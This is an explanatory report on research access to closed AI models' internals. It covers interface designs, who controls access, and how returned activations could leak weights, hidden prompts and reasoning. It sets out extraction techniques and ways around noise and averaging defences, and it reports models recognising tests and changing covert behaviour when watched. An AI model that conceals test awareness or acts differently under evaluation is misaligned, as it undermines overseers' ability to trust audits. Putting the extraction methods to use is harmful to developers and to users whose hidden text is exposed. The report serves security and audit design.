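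The tests of remote use covered models with up to 66 billion parameters. They provide little evidence about waiting times on a busy service, where many researchers would send requests to the same copy of a model.

### Which models does NDIF serve?

NDIF serves only open-weight models. In April 2026, it listed several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* showed Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20b, the older GPT-J-6B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Researchers can also ask NDIF to load other models.

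Access is free. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that the publicly funded hardware, at the University of Illinois, is for research and education users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Others can run NNsight on their own machines. A browser version called Workbench needs no programming.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that companies could adopt the design for closed models while keeping the parameters secret, and encourage them to do so. That seems technically possible, but a company would have to change at least three things.

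NDIF lets users work with a copy of a model's parameters, which protects the original from changes but would not keep the parameters secret. A company would need to block requests for the parameters and restrict which other values a researcher can save.

NNsight also relies on the description the researcher downloads in step 1. For a closed model, that description would reveal the number and sizes of its layers, as the pessimistic interviewee predicted. The company could use generic labels such as "a middle layer", but that would make it harder to compare results across models.

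The third change is to the software that serves customers. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, fast serving systems such as vLLM don't let users inspect or alter the model's computation. A company with similar software would have to add those functions or run a second, slower copy of the model for researchers. Bucknall and Trager thought a separate service might be better anyway, because strict security checks would slow down the commercial one.

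### Goodfire's feature API

Goodfire tried a simpler interface with Ember, which it called the first hosted API for this kind of interpretability. Ember supported Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Users worked with SAE features instead of raw activations, so they didn't have to train an SAE or decide which layer to read.

Goodfire's *Quickstart* lists the main functions. A user could search for features related to a subject, see which ones were active in a text, strengthen or weaken them, and save the result as a new version of the model. The user could also make changes depend on the conversation, for example by strengthening the model's refusal feature whenever another feature indicated an attempt to get around its safety rules.

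Users could also build classifiers from the features. In Goodfire's example, a classifier sorted financial news by sentiment with 75 per cent accuracy, using three features with labels such as "gradual improvement" and "business expansion".

According to Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety*, the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before releasing Ember, and also filtered inputs and outputs. Removing the features makes sense for a public product, because customers could otherwise strengthen harmful ones, but an auditor looking for malicious behaviour would want those features most. Goodfire let safety researchers request access to them by email and decided each request itself.

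Goodfire has deprecated the API and its demonstration interface, according to a notice dated February 2026 on the company's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. The notice gives no reason, so the deprecation is not evidence that researchers had no use for the service. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, a profile on an independent directory of APIs, reports that the company is moving its interpretability work into a broader platform called Silico.

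Researchers who used Ember can continue their work elsewhere, since the Llama weights and Goodfire's SAE for the larger model are public. With a closed model, nobody outside the company could repeat or extend the experiments if the developer withdrew the interface. Bucknall and Trager's request for continued access to old versions would therefore apply to the research interface as much as to the models.

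### Three designs for a closed model

A developer could return raw activations, run researchers' code and return filtered results, or offer a fixed set of features and probe scores. The table shows which kinds of experiment each design would allow.

| Experiment | Raw activations | Researchers' code on the developer's servers | Fixed menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new probe | Yes | Yes | Only from the features listed |
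| Train a new SAE | Yes, with very large downloads | Yes, with a lot of computing time | No |
| Suppress signs of test awareness and repeat a safety test | No, because this means changing activations | Yes | Only if the menu lists those features and allows changes |
| Use the J-lens | No, because it also needs gradients and the output matrix | Yes | Yes, if the developer runs it and returns the words |
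| Look for something nobody expected | Yes | As far as the filter allows | Only among the features listed |

#### Raw activations

Returning raw activations gives researchers the most freedom in their analysis. They can try new methods on activations they have already collected, even after the developer has retired the model. The developer sees the researchers' prompts but not what they are looking for, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare a model for an audit.

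In return, the developer has to trust researchers with very revealing data. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximate the model's weights.

The interface would be fairly simple to build, but it would have to move a lot of data. At 60 megabytes per second, the network speed in the Petals comparison, transferring one layer's activations for a billion tokens from gpt-oss-20b would take 27 hours, and transferring all 24 layers' activations would take 27 days.

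#### Researchers' code on the developer's servers

Hosted code supports the widest range of experiments, because it can change activations and compute gradients as well as read values. It also requires the most engineering. The developer needs a secure place to run the code, a way to share computing time, and a filter for the results.

The form of the code affects how hard it is to check. An ordinary program can do almost anything, so someone has to review it or run it in complete isolation. An intervention graph lists every operation and every value it will return. A filter could check that list automatically and, for example, allow one score per token but refuse a full activation vector.

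Researchers have to trust the developer too, because they can't see whether it ran their code on the model it sells or whether it altered the results. If the public API returns log-probabilities, they can partly check by requesting some in the same experiment and comparing them with the API's. This could expose a substituted model, but not a falsified probe score.

Mistakes are also harder to find when the filter hides intermediate values. Bucknall and Trager mention a proposal from OpenMined in which researchers write their code using a mock version of the system before it runs on the real one. OpenAI could do something similar by offering gpt-oss-20b through the same interface. Researchers could check every value on the open model, then submit the same code to run on a closed one.

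#### A fixed menu

A menu is the easiest design to use, and it lets the developer decide in advance what every request may return. Most of the work comes at the start, when the developer has to train SAEs or probes, label the features and test them. The developer would have to repeat much of this for each new model. Ember shows that a small company can do this work for a 70-billion-parameter model.

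The researcher depends on the developer to choose and label the features, and the labels can be as misleading as the refusal label in the sandbagging game. The researcher could discover a misleading label by sending varied texts and watching the score, but couldn't discover a feature that the developer had left out.

This conflicts with the "searching attitude" in ASPIRE. Anderljung and colleagues want reviewers to look for unknown problems, because a company can prepare for a standard checklist, as Volkswagen did when it designed cars to meet emissions limits only during tests. A menu works much better for monitoring known problems than for an investigation.

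Of the three designs, hosted code in the form of graphs is the best for interpretability research on closed models. It covers every experiment in the table and doesn't require the developer to hand over whole activation vectors. The other two could still serve some researchers. Bucknall and Trager propose "differentiated access", in which more trusted researchers get more sensitive access. A company could offer a menu to any registered researcher, hosted code to approved projects, and raw activations to a few teams under contract.

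### Who would decide?

Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever controls access can in effect veto any investigation. A company that both runs the interface and approves the projects can reject the ones most likely to embarrass it.

Several proposals would give that decision to someone else. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board independent of the company's own research, or a separate organisation acting as an intermediary. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that companies, a government body or a partnership of the two could develop a research API, which a third party could manage. They also want governments to require access for qualified reviewers. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) calls on policymakers to create an independently mediated access programme.

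Shevlane goes further and imagines a central hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may do what with each. Smaller developers wouldn't have to build their own interfaces. A frontier company would have more to lose, because the hub would hold another copy of its weights that someone could steal. The company could avoid this risk by keeping the weights itself and having an independent board approve projects.

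More recent work concentrates on rules and security. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, studied access to closed frontier models by evaluation companies and independent researchers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* describes an Access–Risk Matrix for matching kinds of access to threats and safeguards, and recommends time limits on access. The project deliberately does not focus on particular evaluation methods, so it complements a technical design like NNsight's but can't replace one.

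RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of a May event, reports that there is still no shared working definition of access. Without one, a company could promise an evaluator access to a model's internals and deliver only log-probabilities, when the evaluator expected to read and change activations.

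## What would such an interface give away, and which limits would contain it?

In principle, an interface that returned every activation would give away the model's weights. A customer could solve for each weight matrix using the numbers that enter it and the numbers that come out. Published attacks have so far recovered small networks and single layers of larger ones. A company can contain most of the leak by returning only scores calculated on its own servers, but it also has to limit which scores a customer can request.

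### The output matrix

From logits alone, an outsider can recover the output matrix W only up to an unknown change of basis. The last hidden vectors remove that uncertainty. In the five-token toy model, the logit for "loud" was 0 when the hidden vector was (1, 2) and 3 when it was (2, 1). If the row of W for "loud" is (a, b), then

a + 2b = 0

2a + b = 3

The only solution is a = 2 and b = −1, which is the row in the toy model. The same two prompts give every other row. In general, if H holds as many independent hidden vectors as the model has hidden dimensions, and Z holds the matching logits, then

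W = ZH⁻¹

For a model with a hidden dimension of 8,192, this takes 8,192 token positions, or one long document. An attacker would collect more to average out rounding errors. Carlini and colleagues mention a similar attack from 2021 on a model with public early layers and a private final layer, so the attacker could calculate the hidden vectors without special access.

Log-probabilities work almost as well as logits if the API returns them for every token. An attacker can use them to recover each row relative to that of one reference token, which is enough to reproduce all the model's probabilities. If the API returns only 20 per position, the attacker gets 19 usable equations from each. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about 819 million unknowns, so the attacker would need at least 43 million positions, and rare tokens might never appear among the 20. Capping the number of log-probabilities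 therefore still offers some protection when a customer can see the last hidden vectors.

The vectors that enter the first layer would reveal even more. If the interface returned them for a model that adds no position vectors, a user could get the whole table of token vectors by sending a text that contains every token once, without solving any equations.

### One layer at a time

Someone trying to copy a model from its outputs alone has to work out all its layers at once. With the activations from before and after each layer, they can copy each layer separately, because they know its inputs and the correct outputs. A mistake in the copy of layer 10 then doesn't affect the data used to copy layer 11.

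The difficulty of each problem depends on how much the interface shows inside the layer. Many current models, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, use a feed-forward block of the form

y = Wₒ(σ(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x)

Here W_g and W_u each multiply the input x, σ is a fixed function applied to each entry of W_g x, and ⊙ multiplies the result by W_u x entry by entry. Multiplying by Wₒ then gives the output y.

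If the interface returns the values between these steps, the attacker can find all three matrices by solving linear equations, as with the output matrix. In the small model Qwen3-0.6B, x has 1,024 entries and the intermediate vectors have 3,072. In exact arithmetic, 1,024 positions with linearly independent input vectors would determine W_g and W_u, and 3,072 would determine Wₒ. The same method applies to the weight matrices in attention if the interface returns the vectors before and after each matrix multiplication.

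Activations are rounded, usually to 16 bits, so the solution would be approximate. It would be least accurate along directions in which activations from ordinary text hardly vary.

If the interface returns only x and y, the equations are no longer linear, and the attacker needs either a specialised method or ordinary training. A company therefore reveals much less about its weights by offering layer outputs than by offering every intermediate value.

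### How far have attacks got?

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists several open questions about each form of access: how it affects the risk of theft, what research it makes possible, how it affects misuse, and how to reconcile researchers' needs with commercial and safety concerns. The table gives a partial answer on theft.

| What the attacker sees | What it reveals | Evidence |
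|---|---|---|
| Last hidden vectors and all logits | The output matrix | Proved by linear algebra |
| Values on both sides of every weight matrix | All those matrices | Follows from the same algebra, untested on a large model with rounded values |
| Exact outputs for chosen inputs | All the weights of a simple network | Shown for up to about 1.2 million weights |
| One feed-forward block's outputs for chosen inputs | That block's weights, approximately | Shown for blocks from small language models |
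| Layer outputs only, for ordinary text | The weights of a large transformer | Untested |

The third row comes from research that treats a model's weights like a secret key. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, attacked networks that use ReLU, the same activation function as in an SAE. The output of such a network changes linearly with its input until a neuron switches on or off and the slope jumps.

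Suppose a neuron calculates max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). At the point where it switches on, the slope of the model's output with respect to x₁ changes by −2 times as much as the slope with respect to x₂. This ratio gives the neuron's weights, apart from their scale and sign, and a further step finds the sign. An attacker who knows the first layer can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way. An interface that returned activations would save the attacker this work.

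The 2020 attack recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. Later work reduced what the attacker needs:

- *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) prevented the computing time from growing exponentially with the number of neurons. It demonstrated the method on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights.
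- *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) used only the predicted label instead of exact output values. A network with 100,000 weights took several hours on one processor core.
- *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) combined the two advances and recovered about a million weights, though it left a complete end-to-end attack to future work.

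All of these attacks relied on knowing the number and width of the layers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement for fully connected ReLU networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. They guess a layer's width, then check the guess against the weights they recover for the next layer. If the guess is 10 and the true width is 8, each recovered set of weights ends in two zeros. If this result carries over to transformers, hiding layer sizes from researchers may give a company little protection.

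A model with 70 billion weights is about 58,000 times the size of the largest of these networks. Carlini and colleagues' 2024 paper on commercial models gives other reasons why the older attacks don't work on them. Language models accept tokens, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount. The models also use activation functions other than ReLU, contain attention and rescaling steps, and return rounded outputs.

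Two papers from August 2026 deal with activation functions other than ReLU. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) recovered single feed-forward blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by feeding in vectors of their choice and reading the block's output. A normal API doesn't allow this, and how to infer a block's responses from the whole model's outputs remains unsolved. But a research interface that let customers both set and read activations would provide what the attack needs.

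When six Qwen blocks ran in 64-bit arithmetic, their copies had typical errors below 0.001 per cent, measured on 128 of each block's 1,024 outputs. Rounding at lower precision made the copies less exact but not useless. In four tests at lower precision, typical errors were between 0.3 and 4.6 per cent, and none of the copies matched every stored weight.

The full procedure took about 28.5 million queries for some of the Qwen blocks. A feed-forward block processes each token position separately, so a customer who could set the vector at every position could fit 1,000 queries into one 1,000-token request and would need only about 28,500 requests.

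A customer who can only read activations can't run this attack, so a company should treat permission to change them as a separate risk. Changing activations can also weaken a model's safeguards.

### Training a copy

A competitor doesn't need the exact weights. It can train a student model to produce similar activations as well as similar text, for example by minimising

L = L_text + β Σ ‖A sₗ − hₗ‖²

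Here hₗ is the original model's vector at layer l, sₗ is the student's vector at a matching layer, and β sets how much weight the activations get. The matrix A converts between vectors of different sizes. Both models have to split the text into the same tokens, or their positions won't line up.

A student model trained on text gets one correct token at each position. Activations from an 80-layer model with a hidden dimension of 8,192 would give it 655,360 target numbers. The student could probably learn more from each document, but many of those numbers carry overlapping information, so their count doesn't show how much more.

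The second August paper, *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026), gives some evidence from very small models. Hasan and Vassilev attacked image classifiers with four layers and a hidden dimension of 64. They fed 8,193 chosen inputs to one feed-forward block and recovered the directions of its first set of weights. They then trained the rest of a replacement block on 12,000 pairs of ordinary inputs and outputs.

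With the replacement installed, the classifier agreed with the original on 93 to 95 per cent of images, and its accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. The other three feed-forward blocks and the rest of the model were unchanged. Copying every block would introduce more errors, which could build up from layer to layer.

These results suggest that fitting one layer at a time is practical. Distilling a large model already works with text alone, and the results don't show how much activations would help. If they helped only a little, a company would have less reason to fear a competitor with access to them.

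### Recovering text from activations

Activations can also expose the text that produced them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same last hidden vector, assuming that training starts from random weights and the model's functions are smooth. It also reports no collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in any of the models tested.

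The proof applies to exact real numbers, while computers store rounded ones. A vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each has 131,072 bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are more possible 8,000-token prompts than such vectors, so some of those prompts must share a vector. But most of them would be meaningless strings, so rounding does little to protect ordinary text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also mentions finite precision, and sketches how the proof extends from hidden vectors to the model's full list of output probabilities.

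Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery method, SIPIT, uses the vectors at every position of one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces a matching vector. It then keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per 20-token prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered every token on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with weights stored in 4 bits, trying about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary on average.

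In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), a different search method exactly recovered 97.5 per cent of 10-token excerpts from GPT-2's hidden states. It was much slower than SIPIT, but it could detect its own mistakes because a wrong token made the mismatch between vectors grow enormously. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that GPT-2's last-layer vectors are as sensitive as the original text.

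Both methods need the model's weights, which an API customer doesn't have. But an interface that returned activations for any text could substitute for the weights. The customer could submit each candidate token and compare the returned vector with the one from the unknown text. With GPT-2's vocabulary and no gradients, this would take about 25,000 attempts per token on average.

A researcher who wrote the prompt has nothing to recover. The risk is to text that the researcher isn't supposed to see:

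- A company might share activations from real conversations and believe that removing the words had made them anonymous.
- If the interface returns the vectors at the positions of an application's hidden instructions, the instructions are recoverable.
- Hidden reasoning would be exposed in the same way. This would undo one of the main defences against distillation.

Leaving out the vectors at hidden positions would block SIPIT, but later vectors would still carry some information about the earlier text because they depend on it. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the last vector alone is enough in principle to recover the text, but they leave an efficient method for doing so to future work.

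### How much data is too much?

For a model with 80 layers and a hidden dimension of 8,192, the layer outputs at two bytes per number take up

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 megabytes per token. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, also at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes. The table shows how many tokens a customer could process before the results were as large as the weights.

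| Result | Bytes | Tokens to reach 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| All layer outputs for each token | 1,310,720 | 107,000 |
| One layer's output for each token | 16,384 | 8.5 million |
| One probe score for each token | 2 | 70 billion |
| One probe score for each 1,000-token transcript | 2 | 70 trillion |

At about 107,000 tokens, the length of a novel, the number of returned values equals the number of unknown weights. Fewer values generally don't contain enough information to determine every weight. Even that many don't guarantee a solution, so a customer who downloads the activations for a novel doesn't necessarily have enough to recover the weights.

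A model's weights may be hard to recover from its layer outputs, partly because neighbouring layers return similar versions of the same running vector, so their values overlap. Ordinary text also tests only some of what a layer can do, and weights that hardly affect the results are hard to estimate. The equations for layer outputs are non-linear, so finding a solution may take far too much computing even when only one exists.

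Small downloads can also reveal secrets. The 8,192 last hidden vectors needed to find the output matrix total only 134 megabytes, about a thousandth of the size of the weights. A single number can reveal the hidden dimension. A limit on volume prevents anyone from downloading an exact copy of all the weights, but gives little assurance that smaller secrets are safe.

### What each limit stops

| Limit | What it makes harder | Research it prevents or weakens |
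|---|---|---|
| Return only probe scores | Collecting whole vectors | Training new probes or SAEs outside the company |
| Return only averages over many texts | Fitting non-linear layers | Studying individual answers |
| Random projection | Solving for exact weights | Using existing SAEs, precise steering |
| Added noise | Taking accurate readings | Measuring small effects |
| Query budget | Any attack that needs more data than the budget | Training SAEs, large searches for rare behaviour |
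| One middle layer | Fitting single layers, finding the output matrix | Tracing information through the network, using the J-lens |
| Vetted users | Anonymous collection through many accounts | Work by researchers the company rejects or can't check |
| Secure enclave | Reading the other party's secrets directly | Large experiments, if the enclave is too slow |

#### Scores and averages

Returning one score instead of 8,192 numbers is the most effective of these limits, but it fails if customers can submit any probe they like. Suppose the hidden vector is (2, −1, 0.5). A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) returns the first entry, (0, 1, 0) the second and (0, 0, 1) the third. With 8,192 such probes, a customer could read a whole vector. Converting the score to a number between 0 and 1, as is usual, doesn't help because the customer can reverse the conversion. Returning only "yes" or "no" slows the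 customer down, but one who can adjust the threshold can still find the value.

The company therefore has to limit how many different probes a customer may run on the same text. This limit would hardly affect a researcher who runs one finished deception probe on thousands of transcripts. It would hinder someone still comparing hundreds of candidate probes more, though the company's servers could do that comparison and return only the best probe.

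Averages have two weaknesses. A customer who gets the average vector for 1,000 texts and then for 999 of them can work out the missing text's vector by converting both averages to totals and subtracting one from the other. Averaging also doesn't protect a linear step such as the output matrix, because an attacker can solve the equations from averages just as well as from single vectors. In the toy model, the average hidden vector for the first two prompts is (1.5, 1.5), and the average logit for "loud" is 1.5. Applying the row (2, −1) to the average vector gives 2 × 1.5 − 1.5, which is also 1.5.

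Averages protect non-linear layers better, and they are enough for some research, such as making a steering vector from the difference between two averages.

#### Random projection and noise

In a random projection, the company multiplies each vector by a secret random matrix and returns the resulting shorter vector. Reducing 8,192 numbers to 256 cuts the volume of data by a factor of 32 and roughly preserves the angles between vectors. The typical error in the similarity of two unrelated vectors would be about 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. Probes might still detect strong signals in the shortened vectors but miss faint ones.

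The projection has to discard information to be useful. If the company only rotated the vectors and kept all 8,192 numbers, an attacker would recover the weights in the rotated coordinates, and a copy built from them would work just as well. The company also has to use the same projection every time, because several different projections of the same text would together reveal the whole vector.

An attacker can also reduce added noise by repeating queries. If each reading has a random error of 0.1, averaging 100 readings of the same text reduces the error to 0.01. The company could add the same noise each time a text is repeated, but an attacker who fits weights to readings from many different texts would still average out much of the noise.

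Hasan and Vassilev tested noise and rounding as defences. Each greatly reduced what a fixed version of their attack recovered. But when they made larger changes to the input, they could again distinguish the block's response from the noise or rounding error. The recovered directions had an average similarity to the true ones of 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise, about as good as without any defence. A company that tests noise only against an existing attack could easily overestimate its protection.

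Noise also has to be large to hide text. SIPIT still recovers the text if the error in each vector is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. That distance depends on the model, the layer and the preceding text, so no single noise level suits every layer.

#### Budgets and layers

A budget works best when it limits how many numbers are returned instead of how many requests are made. With a budget of 100 megabytes, a project could download about 6,100 vectors from one layer of the 80-layer model. That is enough to train the earlier example of a deception probe on 1,000 statements, but fewer than the 8,192 vectors needed for the output matrix. Training an SAE on a billion tokens would take 16.4 terabytes, so it would have to be done on the company's servers.

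Two projects that combined their data would have more than 8,192 vectors. The company could prevent this by returning only vectors from a middle layer, such as layer 40. This would split the copying problem into two halves of 40 layers each, far from isolating a single layer. Researchers could train probes on that layer, but they couldn't follow information from the layer where it first appears to the layer where it affects the answer.

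On this evidence, a company could reasonably give researchers a small quota of activation vectors from one middle layer and a much larger quota of scores. It could run experiments on other layers itself and return only the final measurements. An attacker who stayed within those limits might still improve a copy of the model, but couldn't download the weights or isolate each layer.

### Vetting and secure enclaves

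Vetting makes the technical limits easier to enforce, because someone whose identity is known can't easily open thousands of accounts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining vetting with non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, records of what each evaluator did, and access limited to what the task requires. For the most sensitive material, evaluators could work in a supervised room at the company.

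Charnock and colleagues think these safeguards can probably make the security risks manageable. They base this largely on practice in other industries, not on attempts to extract a model through such an interface. They also warn that companies may lack staff to run the safeguards, and that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

Vetting researchers protects the company but not the researchers. An auditor may want to keep test questions private so that the company can't prepare the model for them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that neither current nor proposed arrangements give both sides enough privacy, and that evaluators' privacy has received particularly little attention.

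A secure enclave could help with both. It is a protected area of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't normally read. The company would load its encrypted weights, and the researcher would load encrypted prompts and code. The enclave can issue a signed record of the code and weights it used. That record would make it much harder for a company to falsify a probe score, though the researcher would still need proof that customers get a model with the same weights.

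Reuel and colleagues describe a proposal to combine enclaves with multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. An evaluator could then test a model without direct access to the unencrypted weights. They list as an open question whether such tools can support research close to what white-box access allows. According to Charnock and colleagues, the tools still need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. Enclaves, for example, require all parties to be online at the same time.

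Even with an enclave, the company and the researcher still have to agree on an output filter, because the enclave doesn't determine which results are safe to release. If the approved code returns every activation, the researcher can solve the same equations as before. Both sides could check the filter's code together before the experiment, and the enclave would then apply it without showing the company the researcher's prompts.

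## Who has access beyond the public API today?

A few outside organisations see more of closed models than customers do, but most of the extra access is to text. They can read a model's full reasoning, prompt unreleased versions and study internal documents. Only Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI clearly includes a model's internal values, and it is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers. Published descriptions of these arrangements rarely mention log-probabilities.

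The table covers arrangements that evaluators or companies had announced by late November 2026. METR is a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced models, Apollo Research specialises in detecting deception by AI systems, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab.

| Evaluator | Arrangement | Access described | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Internal models and their reasoning, non-public documents | Not mentioned |
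| METR | Inside Anthropic, since October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, with some exclusions | Not specified |
| METR | Inside OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Not mentioned |
| Apollo Research | Joint project on OpenAI's o3 | Reading and editing the model's reasoning | Not mentioned |
| Apollo Research | Inside OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems | Not mentioned |
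| Transluce | Inside OpenAI, six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models with their reasoning, some internal evaluations | Not mentioned |
| Goodfire | Inside OpenAI | Model internals during training | Yes |

"Not mentioned" does not mean that the company refused. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that companies usually grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

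### Testing before release

In a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents used inside the four companies might act against their developers. METR could read the reasoning of internal models, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which relays METR's announcement. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control over the report.

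Other reviews rely on documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of an Anthropic risk report. It uses evidence from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such documents can show how a company reached a conclusion, but reviewers can't use them to rerun its measurements.

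Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. Evaluators need a version without safeguards to measure what a model can do, and the finished product to check how much of that users can get it to do. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. The article mentions CAISI only as another body that companies allow to test models, so it is unclear whether CAISI sees log-probabilities or activations.

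Evaluators also often have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research received one early version on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, according to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Ivanov adds that Apollo Research said it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment partly because the model was strongly aware of being tested.

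### Why Apollo Research wants activations

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume every advanced model may recognise a test. Evaluators with text-only access have two poor options: trust the model's good behaviour, or look in its written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test.

Editing that reasoning gives stronger evidence. In the project on o3, removing passages in which the model speculated about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Inserting such passages in another condition lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Because removal and insertion had opposite effects, it is less likely that the rate changed simply because the reasoning was disturbed. The experiment required permission to rewrite reasoning that ordinary customers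 can't see, but it didn't require access to activations.

If a model suspects it is being tested but never writes this down, editing its text can't reveal the suspicion. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's activations found unspoken test awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness stated in the reasoning. If both figures describe the same set of tests, someone reading only the text would have found about one case in nine. Another analysis, which used a tool that translates activations into words, found signs of unspoken awareness 16 per cent of the time, and the outside summary of the Mythos Preview results gave a higher share. These differences suggest that the results depend heavily on the method and the choice of tests, and outsiders can't compare the methods without the activations.

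Apollo Research therefore asks for several kinds of access:

- the model's raw reasoning
- fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards
- activations from the intermediate layers
- "steerable endpoints", which would let evaluators question a model while the company suppresses its awareness of being tested

A company could offer a steerable endpoint that returns only text and uses a steering vector the company chooses. This would expose much less than an interface that accepts any vector, which the published attack on feed-forward blocks requires. Anthropic has already suppressed test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it has at least the basic method for steering.

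Apollo Research also proposes a parity rule, under which outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company used in its own evaluations, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This is a modest demand, because the company will already have built the tools. But a company that never examined its models' activations wouldn't have to give evaluators access to them, and the rule could discourage companies from examining them.

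The case for activations is strongest when evaluators have a specific question, such as whether the model has recognised a test. Apollo Research also claims that signals in activations are harder to train away than signals in text. AuditBench gives some reason for doubt, because its agent did slightly worse with activation tools than with chat alone on the models most heavily trained not to confess.

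### Access levels and assurance levels

Two papers from January 2026 propose standard terms for outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, which combine access to the model with information about it. The examples below come from their lists of possible methods and disclosures.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: questioning the unreleased model, reading its reasoning, testing it without safety training or filters | Minimal: the system prompt, a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
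| AL2 | Grey-box: log-probabilities, logits, some activations, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Substantial: how the company ran its tests, how well its filters work | A large gain in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: all activations, gradients and logits, with permission to change internal states | Comprehensive: full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

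The access levels don't correspond exactly to what customers can buy. Anyone who pays for GPT-4.1 can get up to 20 log-probabilities per token until January 2027. An evaluator with only AL1 access to GPT-6 Astra could read its private reasoning and test it without its safeguards, but would get no log-probabilities.

AL2 is also broad. A company could describe its access as grey-box if it returned one log-probability per token or activations from several layers. One log-probability per token reveals little about the weights if customers can't alter the logits, while activations from several layers could help someone copy individual layers. An evaluator negotiating a contract should therefore ask for a list of the values returned and permissions granted, as well as the access level.

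Giving most evaluators log-probabilities as well would take few resources. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities allow more precise estimates of what a model tends to do than sampling alone, which matters most when an evaluator has only a week.

Brundage and colleagues instead measure how much confidence an audit justifies. Their AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1 to AAL-4 and apply to a whole company, including its security and its decisions about safety.

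- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of frontier AI.
- AAL-2 needs more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

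Even an evaluator who receives every activation from a model might have no proof that the company uses the same model internally or sells it to customers. Proving that would take records, inspections or cryptographic evidence.

Brundage and colleagues say auditors' access should be proportional to the audit's scope and intended level of assurance, and may need to include model internals. They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, since a new model version can outdate an audit within days. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who have relevant experience but also stand to gain from more auditing.

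### METR inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. By late November, Anthropic's arrangement with METR had produced a report, while OpenAI had signed agreements for shorter and narrower pilots.
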